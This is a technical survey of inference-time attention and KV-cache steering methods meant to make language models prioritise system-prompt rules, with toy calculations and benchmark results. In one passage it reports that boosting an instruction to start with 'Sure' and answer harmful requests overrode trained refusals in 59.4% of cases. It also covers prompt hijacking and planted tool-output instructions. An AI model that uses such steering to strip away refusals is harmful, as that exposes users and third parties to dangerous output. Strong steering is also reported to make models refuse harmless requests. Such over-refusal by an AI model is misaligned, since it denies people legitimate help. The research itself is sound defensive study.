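The softmax, the step that turns scores into attention weights, exponentiates each token's score, $s_t = q_T \cdot k_t/\sqrt{d}$, and divides by the total. Adding log *m* to a token's score multiplies its exponential by *m*:

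$$e^{s_t + \log m} = m\, e^{s_t}$$

The division brings the total back to one. If the boosted span had a total weight of *A*, each of its tokens ends up with

$$\alpha'_t = \frac{m\,\alpha_t}{1 + (m-1)A}$$

So multiplying a weight by *m* and renormalising is the same operation as adding log *m* before the softmax. In the toy head, where the system rule's value is +4 and the user's is −3, multiplying the system's weight by 3.5, or adding about 1.25 to its scores, has this effect:

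| Change | System weight | User weight | Weight on the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | −1.15 |
| System × 3.5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.44 | −0.58 |
| System × 3.5 and user × 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.63 | +0.46 |

The boost halves the deficit but doesn't reverse it. Reversing it without suppression would require a multiplier above 6.75, the ratio of the user's contribution (1.35) to the system's (0.20).

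Suppressing the user's span as well makes the total positive. The weight on the remaining tokens also rises from 0.50 to 0.63, though neither change targets them, because the user's span loses more weight than the system's span gains. This does no harm in the toy head, where those tokens have a value of zero, but in a real head they include the role markers and everything the model has written so far. If the answer already begins with "Je", suppressing the user's request gives more weight to tokens that may favour French.

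### PASTA and the choice of heads

*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method of this kind, PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach). The user marks a span to emphasise. In certain heads, PASTA multiplies the weight of every token outside that span by 0.01 and then renormalises. This is equivalent to multiplying the marked span's weight by 100 before renormalising. In the toy head, marking the system rule would raise its weight from 0.05 to 0.84 and the total to +3.13, but would cut the weight on the rest of the prompt from 0.50 to 0.08.

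A boost of this size is too much for most heads. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to every head of LLaMA-7B, the model did worse than with no steering on a task that required answers in JSON, a structured data format. They therefore added a profiling stage, in which they steered one head at a time on 1,000 examples from each of four tasks, ranked the heads by the results, and kept those near the top of all four rankings. LLaMA-7B performed best with 50 to 100 steered heads.

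With those heads, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON in 96.6% of cases, up from 60.0%. Putting asterisks around the instruction instead lowered the figure to 18.6%. In another task, the prompt contained an old fact, a new one that contradicted it, and a question that depended on which was current. With the new fact emphasised, LLaMA-7B favoured the new answer in 99.6% of cases, up from 58.5%, and the older GPT-J (6 billion parameters) did so in 98.6%, up from 42.1%. So the new fact was available to both models even in the many cases where they had favoured the old one.

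Too much emphasis also made GPT-J's answers less accurate. Its rate of valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share of answers with the correct content fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. The model followed the emphasised formatting instruction but made less use of the biography it was supposed to draw on.

### A target share or a fixed boost

PASTA applies the same multiplier even where a head already attends to the instruction. *Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, which adjusts the boost to how far attention to the instruction falls short. SpotLight raises attention to a trusted instruction without changing the text. It is unrelated to spotlighting, Hines and colleagues' name for datamarking and similar techniques.

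At each position, SpotLight adds up a head's attention to the instruction, $\psi$, and compares it with a target. If $\psi$ is below the target, every instruction token's score gets the same addition:

$$B = \log \frac{\psi_{\text{target}}}{\psi}$$

If $\psi$ is at or above the target, SpotLight does nothing. It applies this rule in all heads and layers, so it needs no profiling. Venkateswaran and Contractor set the target at 0.1. In the toy head, this doubles the system rule's weight before renormalisation and brings it to 0.095 afterwards, just below the target. The total rises only to −0.90, which still favours the user's instruction.

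SpotLight was tested on seven models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, Granite and Mistral families. One test was IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". SpotLight raised the share of prompts in which a model followed every instruction by 5 to 11 percentage points. In five-turn conversations, it roughly halved the decline in accuracy between the first turn and the last.

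Another of their tests comes closer to a conflict between system prompt and user. The system prompt listed harmful topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to any request about them, and the user then made such a request. With SpotLight, Llama 3.1 8B gave this reply 28.3% more often, and the average improvement across models was 9.7%. These models had already learned in training to refuse harmful requests, so the results don't show how SpotLight would handle a rule that only the system prompt supplies. A higher target produced more refusals, including refusals of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. With PASTA, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmless request.

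Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, argue that setting a target share itself causes problems. Suppose a head gives the instruction a weight of 0.001 because it tracks something else. A target of 0.1 multiplies that weight by 100 and disrupts the head, while a fixed multiplier of 3.5 raises it only to about 0.0035. Their method, InstABoost, adds the same constant *B* to the score of every instruction token in every head and layer. This corresponds to a multiplier of $M = e^B$, which they tuned for each task between 1 and 20.

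InstABoost's moderate, fixed multiplier may also explain why it can steer all heads when PASTA can't. PASTA's 100-fold multiplier overrides the normal behaviour of almost any head it is applied to, whereas InstABoost mainly changes heads that already give the instruction some attention.

### A theory of boosting

Guardieiro and colleagues support their method with a simplified model of attention. In it, the prompt is a collection of rules of the form "if these facts hold, add this fact", and attention spreads equally over all the rules whose conditions hold. Suppose *r* of these come from the instruction and *c* from the rest of the text. With a boost of *B*, the instruction's rules receive a share of

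$$\frac{r e^B}{r e^B + c}$$

A competing rule can still make the model drop a true fact or accept an unsupported one, but it has to push harder than before, by a factor of

$$\frac{r e^B + c}{r + c}$$

With two instruction rules, eight competing rules and a multiplier of 5, that factor is 18/10, or 1.8. With 98 competing rules it is only 1.08. The theory therefore predicts that a fixed boost gives less protection in a long prompt, and also later in a long response, because the model's own intermediate results count among the competing rules. Too large a boost stops the details of the user's task from having any effect, because they are also competing rules, which have no effect below a certain share of attention.

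Guardieiro and colleagues checked the theory on a model trained to solve artificial logic problems. They appended text designed to make the model forget a fact or ignore a rule, and repeated the text until the model did so. Larger boosts required more repetitions. On problems without such text, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% at a boost multiplier of about 12.

With natural language, though, the results were mixed. Guardieiro and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, each with one short instruction, such as to answer as if feeling sad.

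| Type of task | Instruction only (%) | PASTA (%) | SpotLight (%) | InstABoost (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting a persona | 86.0 | 88.5 | 79.0 | 92.5 |
| Expressing an emotion | 69.3 | 82.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 59.4 |
| Answering factual questions | 62.5 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.5 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 64.0 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 |

InstABoost did not help with factual questions or toxicity. Guardieiro and colleagues write that it never does worse than the plain instruction. It scored two points lower on toxicity, but that difference is well within the margin of error. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PASTA, which ran at its original strength on every task while the other two methods were tuned.

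The largest gain came when the instruction told the model to begin with "Sure" and answer even if the answer might be harmful. No text in the prompt opposed this instruction, so the boost must have overcome a refusal that the model learned in training. Attention steering strengthens whatever span the application marks, so it can enforce a system prompt's priority only if the application marks the right text.

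When Guardieiro and colleagues increased SpotLight's strength, its answers soon became irrelevant. Asked to define art while expressing sadness, the model with SpotLight at a target of 0.4 described its own sadness and never mentioned art. It still answered the question with InstABoost at a multiplier of 19.

### Editing the keys

The scores depend on the keys, so a method can also shift attention by changing the keys of the instruction's tokens and then letting the head run as usual. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this with SEKA (Spectral Editing Key Amplification). Editing keys doesn't require storing the full table of attention weights, which fast implementations of attention never write out.

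SEKA first needs to know what a relevant token's key looks like. Li and colleagues built prompts that paired the same passage with a question it answers, with an unrelated question, or with no question at all. They recorded the passage's keys in each case, and in some heads the keys moved in a consistent direction when the passage became relevant. For each head, SEKA uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of data, to build a projection matrix *P* that keeps only the part of a key lying along those directions. It then selects the heads whose keys moved furthest, mostly in the middle and later layers. When the model runs, SEKA adds some of the projected key back to each highlighted token's key:

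$$k' = k + g P k \quad\Rightarrow\quad s' = s + \frac{g\,(q \cdot P k)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here *g* sets the strength. The full method combines two such projections, one from the relevant pairings and one from the irrelevant ones. Unlike InstABoost's constant, the added term depends on the token and on the head's current query, so the boost can vary within a span. The term can also be negative, which reduces attention to the token.

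Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion. On the task with old and new facts, SEKA raised all five models from between 38% and 55% to at least 98%. On Qwen3-4B, random projections in the same heads worked nearly as well as learned ones, reaching 95.0% compared with 99.0%. Random projections probably work because they keep part of each key, so adding that part back tends to increase attention scores that were already positive. The learned directions mattered much more on Gemma 3 12B, where learned projections reached 98.9% and random ones reached 63.1%.

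The choice of heads mattered too. On a task that asked Qwen3-4B to rewrite "he" and "she" as "they", random projections in all heads cut the score from 93.1 to 42.0, while SEKA raised it to 95.2. Putting asterisks around the instruction worked about as well as SEKA (95.8). Asterisks had ruined LLaMA-7B's output on the JSON task, but they now work as emphasis in some models.

In another experiment, Qwen3 models were given 30 passages, one of which contained the answer to a question. The models usually missed answers in the middle of the list. Highlighting the middle passages corrected this, but highlighting all 30 helped less with those answers and sometimes made the results worse. This is partly because a boost applied equally to everything cancels out when the softmax renormalises the weights.

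### Rejecting a harmful change

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) describes DIRECTER, which edits the keys more crudely. It multiplies the cached key of every instruction token by 100, which also multiplies the token's score by 100. A score of 0.05 becomes 5, which increases the token's weight before renormalisation about 140-fold, while a score of −0.05 becomes −5, which shrinks the weight by the same factor. The head therefore concentrates on the instruction tokens that already matched its query and gives the others almost no weight. Kang and Kim found similar accuracy with any multiplier from 10 to 100,000, probably because the concentration is almost complete well before the upper end. Scaling values instead of keys worked less well in their tests.

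So strong an edit would ruin the text if it applied at every step, so DIRECTER decides token by token whether to keep it.

1. The model computes its next-token probabilities without steering.
2. It computes them again with the keys scaled in all layers.
3. DIRECTER looks up the steered run's top token in the unsteered probabilities. It accepts the steered result if that token had at least half the probability of the unsteered favourite.
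4. If the token fails, DIRECTER steers only half as many layers and tries again, keeping the layers where scaling has the most effect on the model's attention outputs.
5. If no version passes, the model continues without steering for that token.

Suppose the unsteered model gives "Je" a probability of 0.60 and "I" 0.35, and steering makes "I" the top token. "I" passes the test because 0.35 is more than half of 0.60. If the probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, it would fail. The test measures how unlikely the new token was without steering, which is a reasonable sign of damaged text but a poor guide to which instruction should take priority. When the system prompt and the user conflict, the test would block the correction whenever the unsteered model gave a high probability to the token that follows the user's instruction.

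Kang and Kim ran all three methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using IFEval and a set of school mathematics problems whose answers had to be in JSON.

| Method | IFEval, all instructions followed (%) | Mathematics, valid format (%) | Mathematics, correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| PASTA, other tokens × 0.01 | 66.7 | 99.2 | 48.1 |
| PASTA, other tokens × 0.1 | 76.5 | 98.9 | 62.7 |
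| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 59.7 | 98.8 | 38.0 |
| SpotLight, target 0.1 | 76.3 | 95.4 | 78.7 |
| DIRECTER | 78.8 | 99.1 | 86.9 |

At high strength, PASTA and SpotLight produced almost perfect formatting but wrong answers, a pattern also seen with GPT-J in 2023. Kang and Kim describe 0.3 as SpotLight's official target, but Venkateswaran and Contractor used 0.1 throughout. At 0.1, SpotLight lost only four points on the mathematics. Adding DIRECTER's acceptance test to the stronger versions of PASTA and SpotLight recovered much of the lost accuracy. DIRECTER also depends on this test. When the number of steered layers was fixed, its accuracy fell steeply as that number grew.

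The size of these gains depends a good deal on the set-up. Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B followed every instruction in 42% of IFEval prompts in Venkateswaran and Contractor's tests and in 73.5% in Kang and Kim's. SpotLight raised the first figure by nine points and the second by about three. Both teams used a language model to rewrite the prompts so that the instructions formed a separate span, but with different rewriting models and slightly different scoring. On Kang and Kim's other models, a 1-billion-parameter Llama and three Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, DIRECTER's gains on IFEval ranged from 0.3 to 3.2 points.

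Some of DIRECTER's effect may have little to do with the instruction. Kang and Kim report that the model scored 77.5% on IFEval without steering and 81.8% with it, averaged over two scoring methods. When they scaled the keys of randomly chosen prompt tokens instead, the model scored 79.2% (±1.1 points). Random scaling therefore produced about two fifths of the improvement, though some of the random tokens may have belonged to the instruction.

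### Whether low attention means little influence

The argument for these methods relies on a low attention weight being a sign that the instruction has little influence. Researchers have disputed that link since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. A weight measures how much of a token's value the head takes, but not how that value affects the output. In the toy head, the rest of the prompt has half the weight and contributes nothing, while the system rule has a twentieth of the weight and contributes +0.20.

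This objection especially weakens evidence like Venkateswaran and Contractor's example, in which Qwen2.5 7B ignored an instruction not to discuss investments and its average attention to the instructions was low. The average covers all heads and leaves out their value vectors, and one failure can't show whether attention is higher when the model complies.

Steering experiments give better evidence because they change the attention weights and observe what happens. Boosting attention to the instruction clearly has an effect, so that attention does have influence. The experiments also support the claim that the instruction is intact, because if its value in a given head contributed nothing to the output, it would still contribute nothing directly after a hundredfold boost.

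They don't establish that low attention caused the failure. In the second toy head, the weights are equal and the values are +1 and −5.6, so the system rule lost only because of the values. Boosting its attention still works, because any multiplier above 5.6 makes the total positive. That is less than the 6.75 the first head needed. In the theory behind InstABoost, every applicable rule also starts with equal attention, and a competing rule wins by having a larger value.

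The cause is even harder to isolate in a full model, because these methods usually steer many layers at once and a change in an early layer affects all the later ones.

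## The case for editing the cached values

Attention steering leaves each token's value unchanged, but a method can edit the value instead. The argument for doing so is that the correction should apply to a span's whole contribution to the next word, which in the toy head is weight times value. A program can measure that contribution during prefill, then rescale the span's stored values once, before the model writes its answer.

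Editing the cached values can work only if the cache carries enough of an instruction to shape the answer. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested how much behaviour the cache can carry by swapping caches between models. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on one behaviour at a time, such as always answering in German, and then had the original model write its answer from the fine-tuned model's cache. The original model mostly answered in German too. When the fine-tuned model wrote from the original model's cache, it mostly stopped showing the trained behaviour. Skills such as extracting records in JSON generally didn't transfer. When Loos and Eberle extended the swap one token at a time, a few positions accounted for most of the shift, many of them in the system prompt and the chat template.

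These behaviours came from training rather than a written rule. The swaps also replaced keys and values together, so the experiment shows that a cache can carry the choice of language, but not that the values alone do.

A model's accuracy with cached text also depends on the template markers around the text. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) stored facts in advance as a cached system message. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B then answered 700 questions exactly as they did with the same message in the prompt. Without the markers, accuracy fell by about six points.

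### Splitting a score by source token

Direct logit attribution (DLA) follows from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. The score of a candidate word *y* is the dot product of its unembedding vector $r_y$ with the final residual vector at the last prompt position. If we ignore normalisation, that residual vector is the token's starting embedding plus everything that the attention layers and MLPs have added to it:

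$$z_y = r_y \cdot \Big(h^{(0)} + \sum_{\text{heads}} W_O\, o + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} \Delta h\Big)$$

The dot product distributes over the sum, so each addition has its own share of the score. A head's output *o* is itself a weighted sum of value vectors, so its share splits again, by source token:

$$r_y \cdot W_O \sum_t \alpha_t v_t = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(r_y \cdot W_O v_t)$$

The term for token *t* is that token's direct contribution through that head, and summing the terms over a span gives the span's contribution. Replacing $r_y$ with the difference between the vectors for "I" and "Je" makes the bracketed expression the toy head's value column.

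*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) introduced this split by source token to study how models recall facts, mainly in Pythia-2.8b. In a prompt such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attended both to the subject and to the words asking for a country, and passed on different information from each. A single score for the whole head would have combined these contributions.

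Chughtai and colleagues treat the final normalisation as a scaling factor. This doesn't affect comparisons between spans of the same prompt, but the factor varies somewhat between prompts. They also warn that the split can mislead in longer texts, because models may store information on intermediate tokens. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn stores part of the English rule, DLA attributes that part to the marker.

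Attention weights are enough when the bracketed term in the formula has the same size at every position. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) identifies scoring by attention alone as this special case. In the toy head, that term's size differs from span to span.

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, applied DLA to instruction conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B, summing each rule's contributions over all heads and layers. The system prompt's rule contributed at least as much as the user's to the first word's score in only 6.52% of conflicts. For comparison, Zeng put both rules in the user's message and attributed one to a majority of people and the other to a minority. The majority's rule then contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.01% of cases.

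These shares fit the model's behaviour but are weak evidence about its cause, because Zeng scored the word the model was about to write. When a model is about to follow the user, the user's rule will tend to have the larger share of that word's score, whether the fault began in the attention weights, the values or an earlier layer.

### V-Steer

Zeng and colleagues, one of whom wrote *Who is In Charge?*, turned this measurement into a method called V-Steer. It requires knowing which tokens make up the system's rule and which make up the user's conflicting one.

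1. The model runs prefill on the whole prompt. V-Steer keeps the cached values, the attention weights at the last position and the scores for the first word of the answer.
2. V-Steer takes the highest-scoring word, such as "Je", and uses DLA to compute how much each of the two spans contributes to its score in every head.
3. It flags a head if the user span contributes more than the system span by at least a small margin.
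4. In the flagged heads, it multiplies the cached values of the system span by 3.5 and those of the user span by 0.25.
5. The model writes its answer from the edited cache, and V-Steer makes no further changes.

Zeng and colleagues chose the two factors using 30 invented conflicts that appear in neither of their test benchmarks. PASTA had to test heads one at a time on separate examples, whereas V-Steer selects them using the current prompt. V-Steer also doesn't change the attention calculation, so the model can keep using fast implementations of attention.

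The flagging rule has two weaknesses. It uses only the first word, which is strong evidence of the answer's language but very weak evidence of whether the answer will have ten sentences. It also uses one word's score rather than the difference between two words' scores. Suppose the system span adds 1 to the score of "Je" in some head and the user span adds 2. V-Steer flags the head, and the edit changes the total from 1 + 2 = 3 to 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, which favours "Je" even more. The edit still helps if the head's support for "I" rises by more than 1, but V-Steer doesn't check whether it does.

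Prefill computes the scores for the first word of the response from the unedited values, so a later edit affects that word only if the model processes the last position again. Later prompt tokens also retain information from either rule that they picked up during prefill, and *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026) reports cases where this was enough to cancel an edit.

### The toy head with edited values

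If the toy head's contributions all come through the score of "Je", the system rule contributes −0.20 to it and the user's request +1.35, so V-Steer flags the head. The two factors then have this effect on the difference between "I" and "Je":

| Span | Attention weight | Value before | Value after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System rule | 0.05 | +4 | +14 | +0.7000 |
| User request | 0.45 | −3 | −0.75 | −0.3375 |
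| Everything else | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | +0.3625 |

The total rises from −1.15 to +0.3625, so the head now favours English. The attention weights haven't changed, so the rest of the prompt still has a weight of 0.50.

Applying the same factors to the attention weights gave +0.46 and raised the weight on the rest to 0.63. The two results are closely related. Attention steering forms the same sum and then divides it by the new total of the weights, *Z*, to make them add up to one again:

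$$o_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_t m_t \alpha_t v_t}{\sum_t m_t \alpha_t} = \frac{o_{\text{value}}}{Z}$$

Here $m_t$ is the factor for token *t*. In the toy head, *Z* is 0.7875, and 0.3625 / 0.7875 = 0.46. So for a given query, one head's output points in the same direction under either edit, and only its length differs.

V-Steer's success can't show that the values caused the problem, because the same two multiplications repair both a head that attends to the wrong span and a head that draws too strong a value from that span. In the second toy head, where only the values favour the user, the same edit raises the total from −1.15 to +0.525.

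The difference in length matters because attention steering also rescales the contributions of everything outside the two spans. The amount changes with every new word, since *Z* depends on the current query. A value edit leaves those contributions unchanged within the head, but it can't free any attention for other tokens. Even with values of zero, the user's tokens would keep their weight of 0.45. *KVEraser* (2026) trains a module to write new keys as well as new values for an unwanted span, so that the model continues as if the span were absent. The new keys can also change how much attention the span receives.

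### Heads that share their values

In the toy head, V-Steer edits values that belong to one head. The Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads compute their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Sharing makes the cache smaller, but a method can't change a value for one head without changing it for the rest of the group.

V-Steer edits a group's shared values if it has flagged any head in that group. This ensures that every flagged head reads edited values, but makes the edit much less selective. If V-Steer flagged 30% of heads at random and four heads shared each set of values, it would edit 76% of the sets.

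Heads in a group also have separate output matrices, so the same value can favour "I" through one head and "Je" through another. An edit that corrects the flagged head may therefore do harm through other heads in the group. Attention steering avoids this problem when it changes the attention weights directly, because each query head has its own weights.

### Results on conflicting rules

Zeng and colleagues first tested V-Steer on the *Control Illusion* benchmark, using the exact text of the two conflicting rules as the spans. The figures are system compliance rates, in per cent, for two of the benchmark's layouts.

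| Model | Prompts | Plain layout, before | Plain layout, V-Steer | Task repeated, before | Task repeated, V-Steer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Short | 6.8 | 83.5 | 6.6 | 85.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Long | 10.8 | 79.8 | 7.3 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Short | 10.1 | 74.2 | 9.1 | 73.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Long | 8.9 | 75.9 | 8.8 | 70.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Short | 14.2 | 83.2 | 4.9 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Long | 17.8 | 74.9 | 4.3 | 83.5 |

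Adding to the system prompt a sentence telling the model that it must always follow the rule never brought compliance above 31.7%. It also left the pattern of flagged heads almost unchanged.

The large gains show that these models had encoded the system prompt's rule well enough to act on it. Like attention steering, though, V-Steer strengthens whichever span it is given. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this with prompts in which the user's message attributed one rule to a CEO and the other to an intern. Llama-3.1-8B followed the CEO's rule in 42.1% of the short prompts. That fell to 14.9% when V-Steer suppressed the CEO's rule and boosted the intern's.

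IHEval is a harder test that covers format rules, conflicts over which task to perform, attempts to extract a secret or hijack the answer, and instructions hidden in tool output. Zeng and colleagues compared V-Steer with a reminder in the prompt that system instructions take priority over the user's, and with models that other researchers had trained to respect this hierarchy. Mu and colleagues built their training data from real system prompts, and Huang and colleagues used programs to check the model's answers during reinforcement learning (RL).

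| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, rules (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, tasks (%) | Qwen2.5-7B, safety (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, rules (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, tasks (%) | Llama-3.1-8B, safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.5 | 38.1 | 11.0 | 17.8 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| Reminder | 16.6 | 21.8 | 14.6 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning (Mu) | 24.9 | 33.7 | 61.2 | 25.2 | 31.4 | 77.1 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO (Mu) | 53.3 | 46.2 | 20.7 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 85.5 |
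| Fine-tuning and RL (Huang) | 53.5 | 47.6 | 37.6 | 54.9 | 59.4 | 60.6 |
| V-Steer | 54.8 | 45.5 | 30.4 | 70.8 | 40.3 | 39.1 |
| V-Steer and reminder | 48.2 | 27.4 | 46.3 | 67.8 | 57.8 | 54.2 |

V-Steer did better than every trained model on format rules, though only narrowly on Qwen2.5-7B. The best trained models did far better than V-Steer on safety. V-Steer helped Llama-3.1-8B resist hijacking (19.2% to 58.7%) much more than it helped it keep a secret (11.3% to 19.4%). Zeng and colleagues suggest the second gain was smaller because keeping a secret requires the model to withhold something rather than carry out an instruction.

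HieraCRO trains models on a large collection of system and user instructions. V-Steer with the reminder had a slightly higher overall IHEval score than HieraCRO on Qwen2.5-32B (65.6% against 65.2%), Qwen2.5-14B (54.2% against 52.5%) and Llama-3.1-8B (47.6% against 46.5%), but a much lower score on Qwen2.5-7B (33.0% against 41.8%). Without the reminder, V-Steer scored higher only on Qwen2.5-14B.

V-Steer has one advantage in this comparison because it found its spans using the benchmark's records, which mark the conflicting text in each prompt, whereas a trained model has to recognise the conflict itself. The gains on task conflicts are also hard to interpret. For those prompts, Zeng and colleagues boosted the user's whole final message, including the instruction that contradicted the system prompt, so the improvement can't have come from suppressing that instruction.

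V-Steer did not help with tool use. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 7.8% to 4.3% on one of the two tool tests and stayed at zero on the other, in which the tool's output contains a planted instruction. With the reminder added, the scores were 0.1% and 11.0%. But the model scored only 7.9% and 0.0% on versions of these tests in which the instructions agreed, so it was failing for reasons other than the conflict. Zeng and colleagues cite the special format in which each model receives tool output as a reason.

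### Finding the spans

The locations of the conflicting rules are known in a benchmark but usually not in a deployed application, so Zeng and colleagues tried other ways to find them. On *Control Illusion*, asking a language model to copy out the two rules worked nearly as well as using the exact spans if the request included one worked example, and less reliably without it. This adds a call to another model for every prompt.

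The simplest alternative boosts the whole system message and suppresses the whole user message. On short prompts in the plain layout, Llama-3.1-8B complied 82.9% of the time with this method, compared with 83.5% with exact spans. But on long prompts that repeated the task, it complied only 49.0% of the time, compared with 79.2% with exact spans.

Using whole-message spans hurt performance more on IHEval's task conflicts. V-Steer scored 10.0% with them on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 40.3% with its usual spans, and 15.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.5%. The user's message often contains the text the model has to work on, so suppressing the whole message weakens that text along with the unwanted instruction. Zeng and colleagues describe V-Steer as robust to the choice of span, which is mostly true on *Control Illusion* but not on these tasks.

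They also tried to find the spans automatically, with a variant called V-Auto. It sorts the heads in one layer into two groups by where they attend at the end of the prompt. For each group, it averages the attention weights and finds the shortest run of tokens that holds a set share of them. The run that overlaps more with the system message becomes the boosted span, and the other the suppressed span.

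V-Auto did worse than whole messages in 11 of 12 comparisons on *Control Illusion*, often by a wide margin. On short prompts in the plain layout, Llama-3.1-8B's compliance was 34.2% with V-Auto and 82.9% with whole messages. On IHEval the two were closer, and V-Auto was ahead on Qwen2.5-7B. Zeng and colleagues attribute the poor results to attention patterns that are hard to tell apart in short prompts. A more basic difficulty may be that V-Auto uses the heads' attention to find the system's rule, and these models often give that rule little attention.

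### Adding a vector to the cache

V-Steer can only rescale what a span already contributes. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, add something new to the cache. They wanted small models to reason step by step, so they wrote pairs of prompts whose worked examples either showed the reasoning or gave only the answer. At the last token of each prompt they recorded the keys and values in every layer, and averaged the differences between the two versions. They then added the resulting vectors, $S^k$ and $S^v$, to the last token's entries in the cache for a new question:

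$$k' = k + c^k S^k, \qquad v' = v + c^v S^v$$

Prefill has already used the last token's entries by the time the cache is ready, so Belitsky and colleagues append a neutral token such as a line break. The model reads the edited entries when it processes that token, so the edit can influence the first word of the answer.

The edit changed the form of the answers more clearly than their accuracy. Llama-3.1-8B's average answer grew from 156 to 297 tokens. Accuracy on a set of science questions rose by 0.9 to 5 points in all six models of 360 million to 8 billion parameters. On school mathematics, however, accuracy barely changed, and it fell slightly in two of the six. Llama-3.1-70B gained 7.4 points on harder mathematics.

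Belitsky and colleagues argue that a single edit to the cache is more stable than steering at every step, because cached entries don't pass through any more layers, so the changes can't build up. This is right about the edited entries. But when the model processes each new word, it reads edited entries in every layer, carries their effect up through that word's residual stream, and stores keys and values that later words will use. The edit's effect can therefore still build up over the answer, even though the vector is added only once.

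None of this involved conflicting instructions. The vector represents a way of answering, so a developer would need a separate vector for each rule, whereas V-Steer can work with any rule whose text can be located.

### Why keys are harder to edit

Pustovit used a similar method to make models write more careful code, with pairs of examples in which one checked for errors and the other did not. Adding the differences to both keys and values at a strength of 1.0 produced valid code in only 27% of outputs.

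The likely reason is the rotation that encodes a token's position in its key, known as rotary position encoding. It turns each pair of entries in the key through an angle that grows with the position *i*, and it doesn't touch the values:

$$k_i = R(i)\, W_K x_i, \qquad v_i = W_V x_i$$

Queries get the same rotation, so the match between a query and a key depends on how far apart the two tokens are. But a difference between two cached keys mixes content with position. Suppose the same pair of entries, (1, 0), occurs at two positions half a turn apart. The cache holds (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so their difference is (2, 0) instead of zero. The difference between the corresponding values would be zero. Even a difference between two keys from the same position has the wrong rotation if a program adds it at another position.

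Multiplying a key by a constant avoids this problem because it changes the key's length but not its direction. DIRECTER could therefore scale keys a hundredfold. The effect of scaling a key still passes through the softmax, whereas scaling a value changes its contribution by exactly the same factor.

Belitsky and colleagues did add vectors to keys as well as values, but in their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, the best strength was about 0.3 for keys, compared with 6 for values. Accuracy changed little as they varied the key strength between 0 and 0.4, so most of the benefit probably came from the values.

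When Pustovit changed only the values, the outputs remained valid at moderate strengths and the code improved. Qwen3-8B's score for checks and error handling rose from 0.60 to 1.93 on a scale from 0 to 9, and Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 1.47 to 2.47. Putting examples in the prompt as text raised the scores to 3.67 and 3.80, so editing the values gave a little over 40% of that improvement in both models.

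Most of the effect came from the middle third of the layers. Editing only those layers gave the full 1.93 on Qwen3-8B and 2.27 on Llama-3.1-8B, while editing only the last third had almost no effect on either model. Pustovit used only 15 coding tasks, and the gap between 2.27 and 2.47 is three checks across all of them, so only the large differences mean much.

The failure of the late layers is one of those large differences, and it matters for how V-Steer chooses its heads. Values in the last layers affect the next word's score most directly, and DLA measures only direct effects. If changing those values does little while changing the middle layers does a lot, the edit must work mainly through what later layers do with it. Pustovit's result concerns coding style, though, and a rule about which language to answer in may affect the score more directly.

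## The case for adding a direction to the residual stream

Pustovit's results suggest that an instruction acts mostly through what later layers compute from it. By the end of the prompt, the model may already have computed which of two conflicting rules it will follow. If the residual stream encodes this outcome consistently, a program could find the direction that separates prompts where the model follows the system prompt from those where it follows the user, and add that direction to the residual stream to influence which rule the model follows.

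Unlike V-Steer, adding a direction to the residual stream wouldn't require finding the conflicting rules in the prompt. It would also work for any rule, whereas each vector that Belitsky and colleagues add to the cache represents one way of answering. Both advantages depend on the model having a single direction for "follow the system prompt", whatever the rule is about. A direction for "write in English" would help the model follow the system prompt only when the prompt asks for English.

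### Directions from averages

The most common way to find a direction is to compare averages. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, ran a model on each multiple-choice question twice, once ending with the letter of an answer that showed some behaviour and once with the letter of an answer that showed the opposite. Their steering vector is the average difference between the residual vectors at the answer letter:

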